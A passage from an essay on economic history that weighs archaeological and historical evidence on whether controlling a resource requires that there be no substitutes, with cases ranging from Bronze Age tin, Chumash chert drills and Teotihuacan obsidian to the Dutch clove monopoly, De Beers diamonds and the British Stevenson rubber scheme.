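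Ling and colleagues present this as a model for others to test and tell readers to add words like "probably" themselves. Much of the detail comes from evidence about the Vikings, who lived more than a thousand years later and left better records. The Viking comparison suggests that the chiefs' control was limited, because free farmers in the Viking period formed guilds to build and crew boats together. If Bronze Age farmers could do the same, a chief's only advantage was that he could raise the resources more easily.

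The mines may have been harder to control than the boats. *Tin from Uluburun shipwreck shows small-scale commodity exchange fueled continental tin supply* (Powell, Frachetti and colleagues, 2022) reports that some of the tin on a ship that sank off the Turkish coast around 1320 BC came from Central Asia. According to The Past's *Isotope analysis reveals origins of Uluburun shipwreck cargo*, the team tested 105 tin ingots and compared their trace elements and lead and tin isotopes, which can link metal to an ore. Washington University in St. Louis' *Findings from 3,000-year-old Uluburun shipwreck reveal complex trade network* puts the Central Asian share at about a third and attributes it to small communities of highland herders in what is now Uzbekistan.

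If that is right, a major trade depended partly on producers outside any Mediterranean king's control. Someone may still have controlled the tin. According to Archaeology Magazine's *Chemical Analysis Offers Clues to Late Bronze Age Supply Chain*, Frachetti thinks the rest of the ship's tin came from the Kestel mine in Anatolia, now part of Turkey, and was probably produced by the Hittites, who ruled the area. The herders may also have controlled a bottleneck. Powell and his co-authors describe them as powerful partners of states, according to Science News' *Complex supply chains may have appeared more than 3,000 years ago*. Isotopes can show where ore came from, but not who dug it or who took a share on the way. Small producers at the start of the chain could have coexisted with a powerful merchant or toll collector further along.

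Buyers could also look for tin elsewhere. In *Isotope systematics and chemical composition of tin ingots from Mochlos (Crete)*, Berger, Soles and colleagues (2019) infer from the chemistry of other ingots that the eastern Mediterranean turned towards European and especially Cornish tin after the eastern trade broke down. They date the change to about 1430 BC but aren't sure how the Uluburun cargo fits. If Powell and colleagues are right about Central Asia, the eastern supply had either survived or recovered a century later. Buyers may well have used both sources, in which case neither set of suppliers could have forced them to accept its terms.

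Old metal was another substitute. People use up salt, but they can melt down a broken bronze axe and reuse the metal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a village has 100 kilograms of bronze and loses 2 per cent of it a year. It needs only two kilograms of new metal annually to replace its losses, and would still have about 90 kilograms if a mine owner cut it off for five years. Archaeologists disagree about how much recycling took place. *The Provenance, Use, and Circulation of Metals in the European Bronze Age* (Radivojević, Roberts and colleagues, 2018) describes sharp disputes over what the chemistry of finished objects shows. People in much of Europe also buried bronze in hoards, often as sacrifices, which removed it from circulation and must have increased their need for imports.

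The scale of production varied widely too. Radivojević and colleagues contrast Cyprus, which made copper ingots in bulk from about 1500 BC, with Iberia, where people made copper alloys and bronze in very small, decentralized operations. A ruler could more easily have controlled a few large production sites than many small, scattered ones. A theory of control that fits Scandinavia, which imported its metal, therefore may not fit a region where villagers could smelt their own.

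### Metal routes and the first cities

Flückiger, Larch and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn of Civilization*, use economic methods to test whether control of metal routes helped create the first cities and states. They think rulers emerged where metal traders had to pass and could be taxed. In Hungary, for example, settlement mounds clustered on fertile lowlands before the Bronze Age. New ones then appeared along the Danube, where a village had only half as much farmland within reach but could tax metal moving on the river.

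To look for this pattern more widely, the researchers divided Europe, Asia and Africa into 10,970 squares, each one degree of latitude by one of longitude. They worked in four steps:

1. They used 3,744 metal objects of known origin to estimate transport costs. Moving goods a given distance by river cost about twice as much as by sea, and by land about six times as much.
2. They calculated the cheapest routes from farmland to the nearest of 121 known copper mines and 47 known tin mines.
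3. They counted the routes through each square, giving more weight to those that served more farmland.
4. They compared these counts with the locations of 64 cities that existed before 1300 BC.

Doubling the number of routes through a square was associated with a 0.26 percentage point increase in the chance of finding a city there, which is large given that only 0.42 per cent of squares had one. Cities might have led people to open mines and clear fields nearby, so Flückiger and colleagues repeated the analysis with natural ore deposits and an estimate of how much plant life the climate could support, and found a similar result. Archaeological sites also became more common along the routes once the Bronze Age began, but not before.

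That supports a link between metal trade and cities, but a busy route isn't necessarily a bottleneck, because traders can avoid a toll if a nearby road is almost as good. The researchers therefore calculated a "blockage cost" for each square, the amount by which total transport costs would rise if no metal could pass through it. No ruler could collect more than this in tolls, because traders would go round, so the blockage cost is the merchants' equivalent of the farmer's cost of leaving.

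Flückiger and colleagues then put route counts and blockage costs into the same calculations to see which better predicted early cities and other signs of hierarchy. For cities, including the blockage cost reduced the estimated effect of the route count by about 60 per cent. They conclude that only the blockage cost predicts these developments consistently, but the route count remains statistically significant in three of the four comparisons, and in China the blockage cost is significant under one method of estimating errors but not the other. They also caution that they cannot isolate the blockage cost's causal effect, and that one measure may look stronger simply because it contains less error.

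The data also have gaps. The 64 cities fall into just 46 squares, and the list of cities comes from sources more than twenty years old. The researchers calculated the routes rather than observing them, and the origin of the earliest tin is still uncertain.

Their best example, the city of Assur in northern Mesopotamia, shows why the last gap matters. Assur stood on poor farmland, but its merchants carried tin from the east to Kanesh in Anatolia. Barcelona School of Economics' *Metal trade, cities, and the rise of inequality* cites an estimate that taxes on this trade alone could have supported 1,000 people. Flückiger and colleagues explain Assur's position partly by saying that Anatolia had no tin. Yet *Characterizing centrality* (2025) cites lead isotope evidence that bronzes made at Kanesh (modern Kültepe) between 2500 and 2200 BC contained local tin. Imports from Central Asia became normal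 only later. Perhaps local tin was too scarce or too expensive to replace the imports, in which case Assur could have taxed the trade even though its customers had another source.

### Iron and its widespread ores

Iron ore is far more common than copper or tin, so iron ought to have weakened rulers who lived off the bronze trade. The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe made this argument in *What Happened in History* (1942). He thought cheap iron let peasants afford their own axes and craftsmen their own tools, which made them less dependent on kings and temples. He thought it also gave more people the means of war.

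Flückiger and colleagues discuss Palmer's related 1962 suggestion that iron helped bring down the Bronze Age states. Ironworking began to spread in the thirteenth century BC, around the time when many cities in the eastern Mediterranean fell. Iron could have deprived those cities of their advantage on the copper and tin routes and armed their enemies. But the timing alone doesn't show that iron caused the collapse. The abundance of iron ore also removed control only at the mine and on the long-distance routes, because smelting and forging the metal still took fuel and skill.

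Evidence from Scandinavia gives Childe's view some support. In Ling and colleagues' account, local iron replaced bronze for many tools and weapons after about 500 BC, and social stratification collapsed for a time. But Scandinavia also lost its foreign trade links in the same period, so it is hard to know how much of the change iron caused. If chiefs had depended on imported valuables as well as weapons, the loss of trade would have hurt them even without a cheaper metal. The substitute was also slow to arrive, since bronze-using chiefdoms in the north lasted some seven centuries after ironworking began to spread further south.

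The change also did not last. Strong hierarchies returned later in the Iron Age as raiding and foreign trade revived. By the Viking Age, from about AD 700, weapons were made from local iron, but chiefs still used imported silver, gold and bronze to store wealth and display rank. A chief could no longer control who had an iron axe, but he could still offer a farmer a place on a ship and a share of the silver it brought home. A farmer who refused his terms had to find another chief or build a boat with his neighbours.

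## Ancient stone and salt that had local substitutes

After a thousand years, a quarry that a chief guarded can look much like one that anyone could use. Turning people away leaves no archaeological trace, so archaeologists have to infer control from what the makers and users of stone tools left behind.

### What workshops, quarries and graves can show

The most common evidence of control is the location of workshops and their waste. Making a stone tool leaves chips and failed pieces, which the maker seldom carries far. If nearly all the waste lies in two or three villages, few villages made the tool, but they did not necessarily prevent others from making it. People who live beside a quarry can make tools with less effort than people a day's walk away, who may prefer to fish and get their tools by trade.

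Counts of waste also depend on how carefully archaeologists sieve the soil. Arnold (1994), in *Studies in Prehistoric Sociopolitical Complexity in the Northern Channel Islands*, compares three excavations of Prisoners Harbor, a village on Santa Cruz Island off southern California. In the late 1920s, diggers who apparently didn't sieve regularly found 104 small stone blades and drills per cubic metre. A crew that mostly used coarse mesh in 1974 found about 7. Arnold's own team, using fine mesh in the early 1990s, found 774. The older digs found fewer than 2 shell beads per cubic metre, while Arnold's found more than 800. Arnold allows that parts of the village may really have differed, but anyone who compares an old dig at one village with a recent dig at another could wrongly conclude that the second village produced more, when its soil was only sieved more finely.

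A second kind of evidence is a change in who used a quarry. Arnold (1990), in *Lithic Resource Control and Economic Change in the Santa Barbara Channel Region*, reasons that an outcrop that never runs out stays the same for centuries, so any change in how people use it must come from their own decisions. But the change alone doesn't show who made those decisions. A chief may have closed the quarry, families may have moved away, or toolmakers may have learned which outcrops were best.

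Archaeologists also look at who owned the finished goods. If these turn up only in rich graves and large houses, leaders may have kept them for themselves, or the goods may just have been expensive. If they turn up in most households, that is good evidence that no chief was withholding them, but a chief could still have controlled the supply and charged for it. The owner of the salt spring, for example, wanted every household as a customer, so his salt would have been in every kitchen in the village.

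To judge how much an excluded household lost, archaeologists also need to find the tools people used when they couldn't get the best ones. They have found a fair number around Santa Cruz Island.

### The drill makers of Santa Cruz Island

The Chumash lived on the coast around Santa Barbara and on the four northern Channel Islands. They had hereditary chiefs, which is unusual among people who hunt, fish and gather. They made beads from the shell of the purple olive, a sea snail, and used some as money. In the opening chapter of *Foundations of Chumash Complexity* (2005), which Jeanne Arnold edited, she and Anthony Graesch write that the islanders made drills and beads by the million. Yet Santa Cruz, the largest island, had only about 1,500 to 1,700 people in its ten historic villages.

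The islanders bored the beads with microdrills, which were slivers of chert with a worked tip. Chert is a hard, fine-grained stone that breaks with sharp edges, and the best in the region came from the eastern end of Santa Cruz. *Ceasing Production in Favor of Consumption* (Holguin 2018) describes Arnold's reconstruction of the drills' history. At first, people on both sides of the channel used drills improvised from small flakes of chert or quartzite. Between about AD 800 and 1150, islanders began to make drills from thin, regular blades struck from chert cores. Santa Cruz sites from late in this period contain 200 to 300 blades per cubic metre. Small numbers of drills and some raw chert also reached the mainland.

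From about 1150, makers in a handful of eastern villages switched to a thicker blade with a triangular section. They chipped the core's ridge into shape before striking, which made the blade's form more predictable, and got only one or two blades from each core. The new drills were sturdier. At about the same time, bead makers began to use the callus, the thickest part of the shell, which was harder to bore than the wall they had used before. Blade densities reached about 1,000 per cubic metre by 1300, and later more than 2,000 at Prisoners Harbor. Because the counts at that village vary so much with the method, the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

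After 1300, the eastern villages traded blades to bead makers at the western end of the island, who finished the tips and bored the beads. The beads then went by canoe to the mainland, where islanders exchanged them for food. Arnold concluded in 1992 that the blade makers were specialists "controlling access to the single chert-source area on the islands".

Research at the quarries supports part of this. Jennifer Perry, in her chapter of Arnold's edited volume, reports that people made the earlier kind of drill at many places on the islands and the mainland, but the later kind only at the eastern end of Santa Cruz. She also studied 66 sites there, and on El Montañon, a ridge with many of the quarries, she counts 17 sites from the centuries around 1150 and only one from after 1300. *Spatial and Temporal Variability in Chert Exploitation on Santa Cruz Island, California* (Perry and Jazwa 2010)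 documents 26 quarries. People had once dug stone wherever it suited them, but quarrying became "increasingly circumscribed" as drill making intensified.

Control would produce this pattern, but so would a change in where people lived. Arnold found that islanders abandoned most of their large coastal villages between about 1150 and 1200, during drought and poor fishing, and founded most of the later ones after 1250. In Perry's survey, the number of beach sites rose from 6 to 13 while the ridge emptied. Toolmakers may have carried stone down to new villages by the sea. Perry also dated many sites by the type of blade on the surface, so she could have missed later visitors who took stone and left no finished blades.

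Perry argues that people are most likely to defend a resource that is abundant, predictable and concentrated, and the eastern chert fits that description better than wild plants do. Guarding 26 outcrops would still have been a lot of work. Keeping outsiders away from that end of the island would have been easier, but the remains found so far don't show that anyone did this.

### A second source of chert

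In *The Cico Chert Source on San Miguel Island, California*, Erlandson, Kennett and colleagues (1997) soon cast doubt on Arnold's phrase about a single source area by reporting good chert on San Miguel, the westernmost of the four islands. They found it in veins, in loose blocks below a ridge and on beaches. One block weighed several hundred kilograms. People had used this stone for some 10,000 years, and a drill from a late village on San Miguel matched it under a microscope. Some of it looks so much like Santa Cruz chert that archaeologists could have attributed drills to the wrong island.

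Erlandson and his co-authors had found no drill making on San Miguel on anything like the scale of Santa Cruz, and they wrote that the second source wouldn't necessarily overturn Arnold's conclusions. They were right to be cautious, because although the find disproves the claim that there was only one source, it would undermine control only if drill makers could get enough San Miguel chert without too much difficulty, and one drill isn't enough evidence to show whether they could.

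Jew, Rick and colleagues (2015) later examined 859 stone pieces from three sites on Anacapa, the smallest of the islands, and concluded in *Lithic Technologies from Late Holocene Anacapa Island, California* that people could get chert on all four islands. However, much of the Anacapa chert was of low to middling quality, and the sites are about 3,000 years old, about 2,000 years older than the intensive drill making.

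Islanders could also do without chert. According to *Local Technology and Shifting Sociopolitics*, a dissertation by Scott Sunell, people in Laguna Canyon, on the south side of Santa Cruz, made small blades and drills from local igneous stone and then imported chert ones after 1150. That they gave up a working substitute suggests the eastern villages weren't charging much more than the better drills were worth. Price may not have been the only reason for the switch. Sunell (2018) argues in *Cultural Dimensions of Toolstone Variability in the Santa Barbara Channel Region, California* that islanders' choice of stone followed custom more than the properties of the material. If so, even an adequate substitute could have given islanders little protection against the villages that supplied chert.

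Holguin describes several mainland groups who managed without the eastern quarries. At S'axpilil, near Santa Barbara, excavators found more than 300 blade cores of local chert. The style of the blades suggests a date before 1150, but radiocarbon dates point to the time around European contact, and the excavation records are too poor to decide between them. At a nearby site from after 1300, people seem to have made callus beads, the kind used as money, with a different type of stone drill. Further north, near San Luis Obispo, people made small drills from local chert by a cruder method, though at one site only 4 of 54 drills showed wear typical of boring shell.

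The island makers seem to have largely stopped sending drills to the mainland by about 1150. This is perhaps the best evidence for deliberate restriction, because mainlanders who could buy only beads had to use worse tools to compete. But Holguin found small numbers of these drills from every period at the mainland village of Shuku, where he had expected none after 1150. Some came across the channel and people made a few locally, so the cut-off was incomplete.

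Holguin suggests that people on the mainland made few beads because buying them from the islands was more efficient. That would be true whether the islanders had shut out their competitors or merely undersold them, so we can't infer which happened from the low output on the mainland.

### Stone, skill, boats or beads

If anyone did have control, it may have come from something other than the stone, such as owning a canoe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bead maker finishes 60 beads a day with an eastern drill and 45 with one made from local stone. The eastern villages can charge him up to 15 beads for the drills he uses in a day. Suppose also that 60 beads buy six baskets of acorns on the mainland but only one basket's worth of food on the island. If one man owns the only canoe, he can take up to five of the six baskets. He has much more power than the drill makers because the bead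 maker's alternative to the canoe is much worse than his alternative to the eastern drill.

The eastern makers' skill was probably an advantage, since their later blades were more standardized and they spoiled fewer of them. But practice alone could account for this improvement, and anyone who had watched the work could take the knowledge to another village. The makers kept their lead for nearly 500 years, which suggests either that they guarded the method well or that few others found it worth copying.

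The boats are a more likely bottleneck. Arnold and Graesch write that high-ranking members of a craft guild built the plank canoes, and that chiefly families had power over several villages at a time. A canoe took skilled labour that an ordinary family would have struggled to pay for. The Chumash also had bundled-reed boats, but these carried less and were worse in rough water. The islands may not have had enough of the asphalt, pine pitch and milkweed fibre that builders needed, which could have left canoe owners dependent on the mainland, where there was enough. People on the mainland coast also built canoes, so an island chief who asked for too much might have lost business to them.

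It is hard to see who could have controlled the beads once they were in circulation. Gamble (2018), in *Origin and Use of Shell Bead Money in Southern California*, finds that callus beads were more widely distributed than other types, so most people had access to them. But money spreads through use no matter who makes it, so the wide distribution is little evidence of who controlled production. Gamble's later argument about dates is a stronger objection to the importance of a monopoly. She thinks Californians were using bead money about 2,000 years ago, many centuries before drill making became concentrated in the east, according to UC Santa Barbara's *An Ancient Economy*. If she is right, the money economy didn't need a monopoly to get started, although a later monopoly could still have exploited it.

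Arnold (1992), in *Complex Hunter-Gatherer-Fishers of Prehistoric California*, proposed that when food ran short, ambitious leaders gained power by directing other people's labour, so the explanation didn't rest on stone alone. The chert on San Miguel and the drills on the mainland don't contradict this proposal. The archaeological evidence supports concentrated production of the best drills. Exclusive control of chert is doubtful, and control of the crossing is more plausible, though nobody has shown how few people owned canoes.

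### Green and grey obsidian at Teotihuacan

Teotihuacan, north-east of modern Mexico City, was one of the largest cities in the ancient Americas, with perhaps 100,000 people at its height in the first half of the first millennium AD. Its people made cutting tools from obsidian, a volcanic glass. Grey obsidian came from Otumba, an easy day's walk away, and green obsidian from hills near Pachuca, about 50 kilometres to the north-east. Green obsidian was better for long, straight blades, but grey served for most other purposes and was well suited to chipped points.

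Michael Spence, in *Obsidian Production and the State in Teotihuacan* (1981), identified roughly a hundred workshops from debris surveyors had collected from the city's surface. He concluded that craftsmen got green obsidian through a state-run network, while most workshops obtained grey obsidian on their own. Other craftsmen worked beside temples and public buildings, probably for the state. On this account, the rulers controlled only the better material. They could have charged for green obsidian, but households could still have had sharp knives made of grey.

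Robert Santley thought the state was much more powerful. In *Obsidian Exchange, Economic Stratification, and the Evolution of Complex Society in the Basin of Mexico* (1984) and other papers, he argued that Teotihuacan dominated obsidian production and long-distance trade, and that wealth from the trade helped the city grow. Green obsidian is easy to recognize, and archaeologists have found it in Maya cities roughly a thousand kilometres away.

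In *From Mountains to Molehills* (1986), John Clark disputed the estimated quantities of obsidian. He argued that a surface scatter might not be a workshop, since it could be household rubbish or waste dumped there from elsewhere. A household that threw away 50 flakes a year would leave 10,000 in two centuries, enough to be mistaken for a workshop. Clark also pointed out that little green obsidian reached the Maya. They had plentiful obsidian of their own in the highlands of Guatemala, so Teotihuacan had almost no power to pressure them by withholding supplies.

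Spence later argued, in *Commodity or Gift* (1996), that much of the green obsidian in the Maya region arrived as gifts between elites. Such gifts can bring influence through prestige, but a Maya lord who received a fine green blade didn't depend on Teotihuacan for his cutting tools.

Excavation has since provided better evidence of state involvement than surface scatters did. David Carballo's *Implements of State Power* (2007) describes obsidian work beside the Moon Pyramid, one of the city's main monuments, where craftsmen made dart points and ritual objects. The location and products make it likely that the state directed this work, but it could have done so without controlling the supply of kitchen knives. The wider monopoly that Santley proposed therefore remains doubtful. The case for state control is good for weapons and ritual goods made at the monuments, and reasonable for the supply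 of green stone.

### Salt, hoes and axes in Mississippian societies

From about AD 1000, people in the midwestern and south-eastern United States grew maize, built large earth mounds and followed chiefs. Archaeologists call these societies Mississippian. Some archaeologists have suggested that the chiefs drew power from controlling useful goods, but the evidence from three of the best-studied goods gives that idea little support.

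At the Great Salt Spring in southern Illinois, people boiled brine in large clay pans. Jon Muller, who excavated there, argued in *Mississippian Specialization and Salt* (1984) that the remains came from groups who visited briefly, made salt and went home. The waste is concentrated at the spring because the brine is there, and it would be concentrated even if every family in the district had boiled its own brine. Salt makers also worked at other springs in the region, so a family turned away from one could have gone to another if it was close enough.

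Richard Yerkes challenged Muller in *Licks, Pans, and Chiefs* (1986), and Muller replied in the same journal. Much of their dispute was about what counts as specialization, especially whether people who practise a craft for only part of the year are specialists. The answer matters for understanding how the salt makers lived, but it doesn't settle whether anyone controlled the spring. A chief could have charged visiting families for a place at the brine, and their hearths would look the same as if access had been free. Muller's evidence therefore removes a reason to believe in control but doesn't rule it out.

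Hoes made of Mill Creek chert, from quarries in south-western Illinois, should have been a better opportunity for control. Farmers needed hoes, the stone came from a small area, and people used these hoes hundreds of kilometres away. Charles Cobb, in *From Quarry to Cornfield* (2000), studied the villages near the quarries and found that ordinary households made the hoes alongside farming and other work, with no good evidence that chiefs ran production. Farmers elsewhere could also use other cherts, or make hoes from mussel shell and the shoulder blades of large animals. These wore out faster, so Mill Creek hoes were worth trading for, but many households supplied them.

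The last case is Moundville, a large mound centre in Alabama, where people used axes of greenstone, a tough rock from further east in the state. In *Moundville's Economy* (1991), Paul Welch proposed that leaders at the centre controlled the making of these axes and distributed them to outlying farms. Gregory Wilson re-examined the greenstone in *Crafting Control and the Control of Crafts* (2001) and rejected this claim for working axes, because much of the supposed manufacturing waste could have come from people repairing and reworking broken ones. Repair is a substitute for a new axe, as melting down old bronze was for new metal. Ceremonial axes took far more skill to make, and leaders could more easily have kept those within their own circle.

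In the table, "rejected" means that the main study of the remains concluded that chiefs did not control the stone or salt, though this does not prove that no chief ever did.

| Good | Substitutes | How dispersed production was | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chumash chert drills | San Miguel chert, igneous stone, mainland cherts, improvised flake drills | Best drills in a few eastern villages; poorer ones in many places | Doubtful for the stone |
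| Chumash bead trade | Reed boats; canoes from the mainland | Many bead makers; number of canoe owners unknown | Doubtful, but more plausible for the boats |
| Green obsidian at Teotihuacan | Grey obsidian nearby; Guatemalan obsidian for the Maya | Many workshops in the city, though Clark disputes how many | Supported in part for supply to the city; doubtful for long-distance trade |
| Grey obsidian at Teotihuacan | Green obsidian | Most workshops found their own supply | Rejected for ordinary tools; supported for work beside the Moon Pyramid |
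| Salt from the Great Salt Spring | Other salt springs | Visiting groups, according to Muller | Doubtful |
| Mill Creek chert hoes | Other cherts, shell and bone | Many households near the quarries | Rejected |
| Moundville greenstone axes | Repaired and reworked axes | No sign that the centre controlled the making of working axes | Rejected for working axes; open for ceremonial ones |

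## Keeping control when many can produce: cloves, diamonds and rubber

A farmer who disliked one Mill Creek household's terms could get the same hoe from its neighbour, without settling for shell or bone. Dispersed production is a different problem from the grey salt on the lakeshore, because the outsiders' good is identical and buyers lose nothing by switching. A holder can destroy the outsiders' production, buy up their output, or get them to join the restriction.

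All of these methods become harder to sustain as outsiders multiply and as the controlled price rises. Suppose, with invented figures, that a holder earns 100 a year and that each outsider could earn 8 by selling at the controlled price. Each outsider wants at least 8 to stay out of the market, so the holder can afford to pay off twelve. If the holder raises the price until it earns 120 and each outsider could earn 15, it can afford to pay off only eight, and more people now have a reason to start producing. A holder that destroys outside production doesn't have to match anyone's profit, but it has to search every place where production would be profitable, and a higher price increases the number of such places. Outsiders who agree to a joint restriction don't have to be paid off, but each can gain by secretly selling more, and gains more when the price is high.

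### Cloves and nutmeg

Around 1600, cloves and nutmeg grew only in Maluku, islands in what is now eastern Indonesia. The Dutch East India Company, which had its own soldiers and warships, first tried to control the spices by buying them all. In 1607 it promised to protect the sultan of Ternate, formally the ruler of much of Maluku, in return for the exclusive right to buy cloves. According to CAPASIA's *An anti-factory?*, growers resented the company's low fixed prices and sold instead to traders from ports further west, mainly Makassar, which also offered them military protection.

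The company turned to violence. After a similar dispute over nutmeg in the Banda Islands in 1621, it killed almost the entire native population. Refugees spread across the region, and communities on the island of Seram took up arms. In 1625 a Dutch expedition burned villages there and killed an estimated 65,000 clove trees by cutting a ring of bark from each.

By the 1640s the company had crushed enough opposition to buy nearly all the world's cloves, and its treaties required it to do so. Officials worried that they would end up burning cloves, but saw no way to cut production without breaking the treaties and provoking more revolts. When local leaders did revolt in 1650 and 1651, the Dutch commander, Arnold de Vlaming, welcomed it as a legal excuse to destroy trees outside the company's own territory. By 1656 he had confined clove growing to Ambon and a few small islands beside it. According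 to Mostert's *Spice War* (2023), the Dutch killed or enslaved most of those who held out on Hoamoal, a peninsula of Seram that had housed more than 10,000 people two decades earlier. They moved the few who remained to Ambon and declared the land an "eternal wasteland". In northern Maluku, De Vlaming let rulers choose between cutting down their own trees for a yearly payment and having the company cut them down without payment.

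The war destroyed so many trees that output fell to about 350,000 pounds a year, less than half of what the company thought the world would buy. Despite the shortage, the company's governor-general, Joan Maatsuyker, warned in 1655 against a very high price, which he said would encourage competitors to look for cloves in new places and plant them where they had never grown. He wrote that planting could ruin the company if it spread too far, because "preventing this everywhere is utterly impossible".

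Enforcement was expensive even at prices the company thought safe. By the early eighteenth century, its post at Ternate cost about 200,000 guilders a year and earned almost nothing from trade. The money paid for forts, garrisons, the rulers' stipends and fleets that searched the islands for forbidden trees. CAPASIA regards this as a necessary investment because it protected the company's sales of spices from Ambon and Banda. The company's prices support that view. De Zwart and Flynn report in *The Significance of Early Globalization* that the gap between Asian and Dutch prices narrowed for ten of sixteen goods between 1600 and 1800. The gap almost vanished for tea, which the company bought in a competitive market, but stayed very wide for the monopoly spices. The company also controlled sugar growing in its colonies, but this was worth much less than controlling a crop's entire world supply,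 because sugar from elsewhere competed with it in Europe and the price there fell a long way.

The monopoly began to fail when Pierre Poivre, a French botanist, organized a search for seedlings in 1770. His ships first tried an island said to be full of spice trees, but a Dutch patrol had just destroyed them. A disaffected Dutchman then directed the French to Gebe, whose inhabitants disliked the company and knew where to look. People on the coast of Halmahera, an island too big to patrol, brought out about 400 nutmeg and 70 clove saplings, which reached the French colony of Île de France, now Mauritius.

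Oxford University Herbaria date the end of the Dutch monopoly to the 1770s. That is fair for exclusive cultivation, but the market changed more slowly. Mostert treats Poivre's success as only the beginning of the monopoly's end, and thinks the saplings taken out during the British occupations of Ambon and Banda, in the wars of 1792 to 1815, mattered more. Cloves reached Zanzibar, off East Africa, in about 1812. According to the College Board's *Zanzibar's Commercial Empire*, high prices set off a rush of planting there from 1835 to 1845, much of it with slave labour. The trees took more than six years to reach full production, so landowners didn't see that they were planting too many until the price dropped sharply in the late 1840s, nearly eighty years after Poivre's voyage.

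If a substitute is anything that outsiders could produce, this case counts heavily against the strict claim that control requires the absence of substitutes. Cloves could have grown on Halmahera, Seram, Mauritius or Zanzibar throughout, yet the company controlled them for more than a century. A defender of the claim can correctly reply that the company had to wipe out almost everyone who actually grew them. So a holder can keep control despite potential producers only while it can afford to stop them from producing.

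### Diamonds

A government or company that can't destroy its rivals' mines can still buy their output. Cecil Rhodes formed De Beers in 1888 by merging diamond mines at Kimberley in South Africa, and within a few years it had about nine-tenths of the world's output. But prospectors soon found more diamonds near Pretoria and in what is now Namibia. From the 1930s, under Ernest Oppenheimer, the company therefore relied less on owning every mine and more on buying other producers' stones. Its sales arm, the Central Selling Organisation, signed contracts with these producers, set quotas and sold boxes of rough diamonds to approved dealers. When demand was weak, it kept stones in its vaults. Even the Soviet Union, which opened mines in Siberia in the 1950s, sold through De Beers. For much of the century the sales arm handled 80 per cent or more of the world's rough diamonds.

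Diamonds suited this method better than cloves would have. A few large mines produced most of the supply, so De Beers needed only a few contracts, and it could store the stones indefinitely. De Beers could also use its stock against members who left. Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, began selling its mostly industrial diamonds independently in 1981. Their price fell steeply, by most accounts because De Beers released similar stones from its vaults, and Zaire returned in 1983.

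Holding the stock was expensive, however. It was worth about $4.8 billion at the end of 1998, more than the organization's sales that year, and financing it at 5 per cent interest would have cost about $240 million a year. Producers outside the system received the higher price without paying any of this. Australia's Argyle mine, the world's largest by carats, left in 1996 and sold its small, cheap stones directly, many to cutters in India. Canada's first diamond mine opened in 1998 and sold most of its output independently, and Russia had been selling outside its contract for years. In 2000 De Beers announced that it would stop supporting the whole market and began to reduce its stock.

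Competition law also helped to end the old arrangement. In 2006 the European Commission bound De Beers to its promise to stop buying rough diamonds from Alrosa, the Russian producer, from 2009. De Beers now sells about a third of the world's rough diamonds by value. Rough diamond prices still rose for much of the decade after 2000, as mines aged and Chinese demand grew, so it is hard to say how much of the earlier price was due to De Beers and how much to the scarcity of good mines.

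De Beers's remaining partners can also ask for a larger share. De Beers gets most of its diamonds from Botswana, through a company it owns equally with the government. The state's trading firm used to receive a quarter of that company's output. Under an agreement signed in February 2025, it gets 30 per cent for five years and then 40 per cent.

Laboratory-grown diamonds are harder to control, because anyone who can buy the equipment can make them and there is no deposit to buy up. They have the same crystal structure as mined stones, though some buyers care where a diamond came from. In 2018 De Beers launched its own laboratory-grown brand, Lightbox, at $800 a carat, far below competitors' prices, to persuade customers that grown stones were cheap fashion jewellery. In May 2025 the company announced that it would close the brand, saying that wholesale prices for laboratory-grown stones in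 jewellery had fallen by about 90 per cent. Three months earlier its majority owner, Anglo American, had reduced the value of De Beers in its accounts by $2.9 billion. Weak demand in China accounts for some of that loss, so it can't all be attributed to laboratory-grown stones.

The diamond trade for most of the twentieth century counts against the strict claim that control requires the absence of substitutes. De Beers influenced the price even though others owned most of the mines and, at times, a fifth of the trade was outside its control. Buying up other producers' stones works while there are few sellers and each has only worse alternatives. This arrangement ended because sellers gained other options. Argyle had Indian customers, and a maker of laboratory stones can sell to any jeweller.

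### Britain restricts rubber

Rubber had far more producers. By 1919 Malaya, under British rule, exported more rubber than the rest of the world combined, according to the Economic History of Malaya's *About rubber*. Two years later rubber was selling for less than it cost to produce. Britain responded in November 1922 with the Stevenson scheme, which limited exports from Malaya and Ceylon, now Sri Lanka. The Dutch refused to join, though British-owned estates in the Dutch East Indies, which grew 25 to 30 per cent of that colony's rubber, agreed to limit their exports.

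*A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods* sets out the scheme's rules. Officials assessed how much each estate could produce in a year, and at first the estate could export 60 per cent of that at a low rate of duty. If exports exceeded this allowance, the duty rose until exporting was no longer worthwhile. The scheme aimed at a London price of 15 pence (1 shilling and 3 pence) a pound. If the average price over a quarter reached 15 pence, the next quarter's allowance rose by 5 percentage points, or by 10 if the price reached 18 pence. If the price fell below 12 pence, the allowance dropped to 55 per cent and could then fall by another 5 points each quarter.

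An estate that exports 60 tons at 15 pence a pound takes in as much as one that exports 100 tons at 9 pence, while an outsider exports all 100 tons at 15 pence. The restriction also had little effect on total supply once outsiders expanded. Suppose the British territories export 70 of the world's 100 units. If they cut exports to 60 per cent, they sell 42, and the world total falls to 72. If the outsiders then double their 30 units to 60, the total rises to 102, slightly more than before the restriction.

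This is close to what happened. According to trade statistics, the British territories' share of world rubber exports fell from about 70 per cent in 1922 to a little over half in 1927, while exports from the Dutch East Indies more than doubled. If other producers had not responded, the restriction would have reduced the British share to about 58 per cent (42 out of 72). The rest of the fall came from growth in other countries' exports.

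The outsiders expanded quickly by tapping more of the trees they already had, and slowly by planting new ones. When prices rose, smallholders could hire people to tap. Purwanto, in *The Economy of Indonesian Smallholder Rubber, 1890s-1940*, reports that some children in Jambi, on Sumatra, missed school to help their parents tap when prices were high. Many of the trees dated from a wave of planting between 1909 and 1912, long before the scheme. New trees took longer to add to output, because a rubber tree can't be tapped until its fifth or sixth year. Smallholders planted heavily in the 1920s, especially in 1926 and 1929, even though some local authorities tried to stop them. Most of the rubber from those trees reached the market after Britain had abandoned the scheme. Jambi's exports rose from 4,300 tons in 1919 to more than 20,000 in 1929 and more than 30,000 in 1937.

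Britain didn't keep the price steady either. The price fell below 12 pence in 1924, and by the end of the year the export allowance was down to 50 per cent. Then American manufacturers began to switch to low-pressure tyres, which needed about two pounds more rubber each. The price rose from 18 pence in January 1925 to 56 pence in June. Under the original rules, raising the allowance from 50 per cent back to 100 took at least five quarters of high prices. By June 1926, after Britain had allowed exports at full capacity, the price was down to 21 pence.

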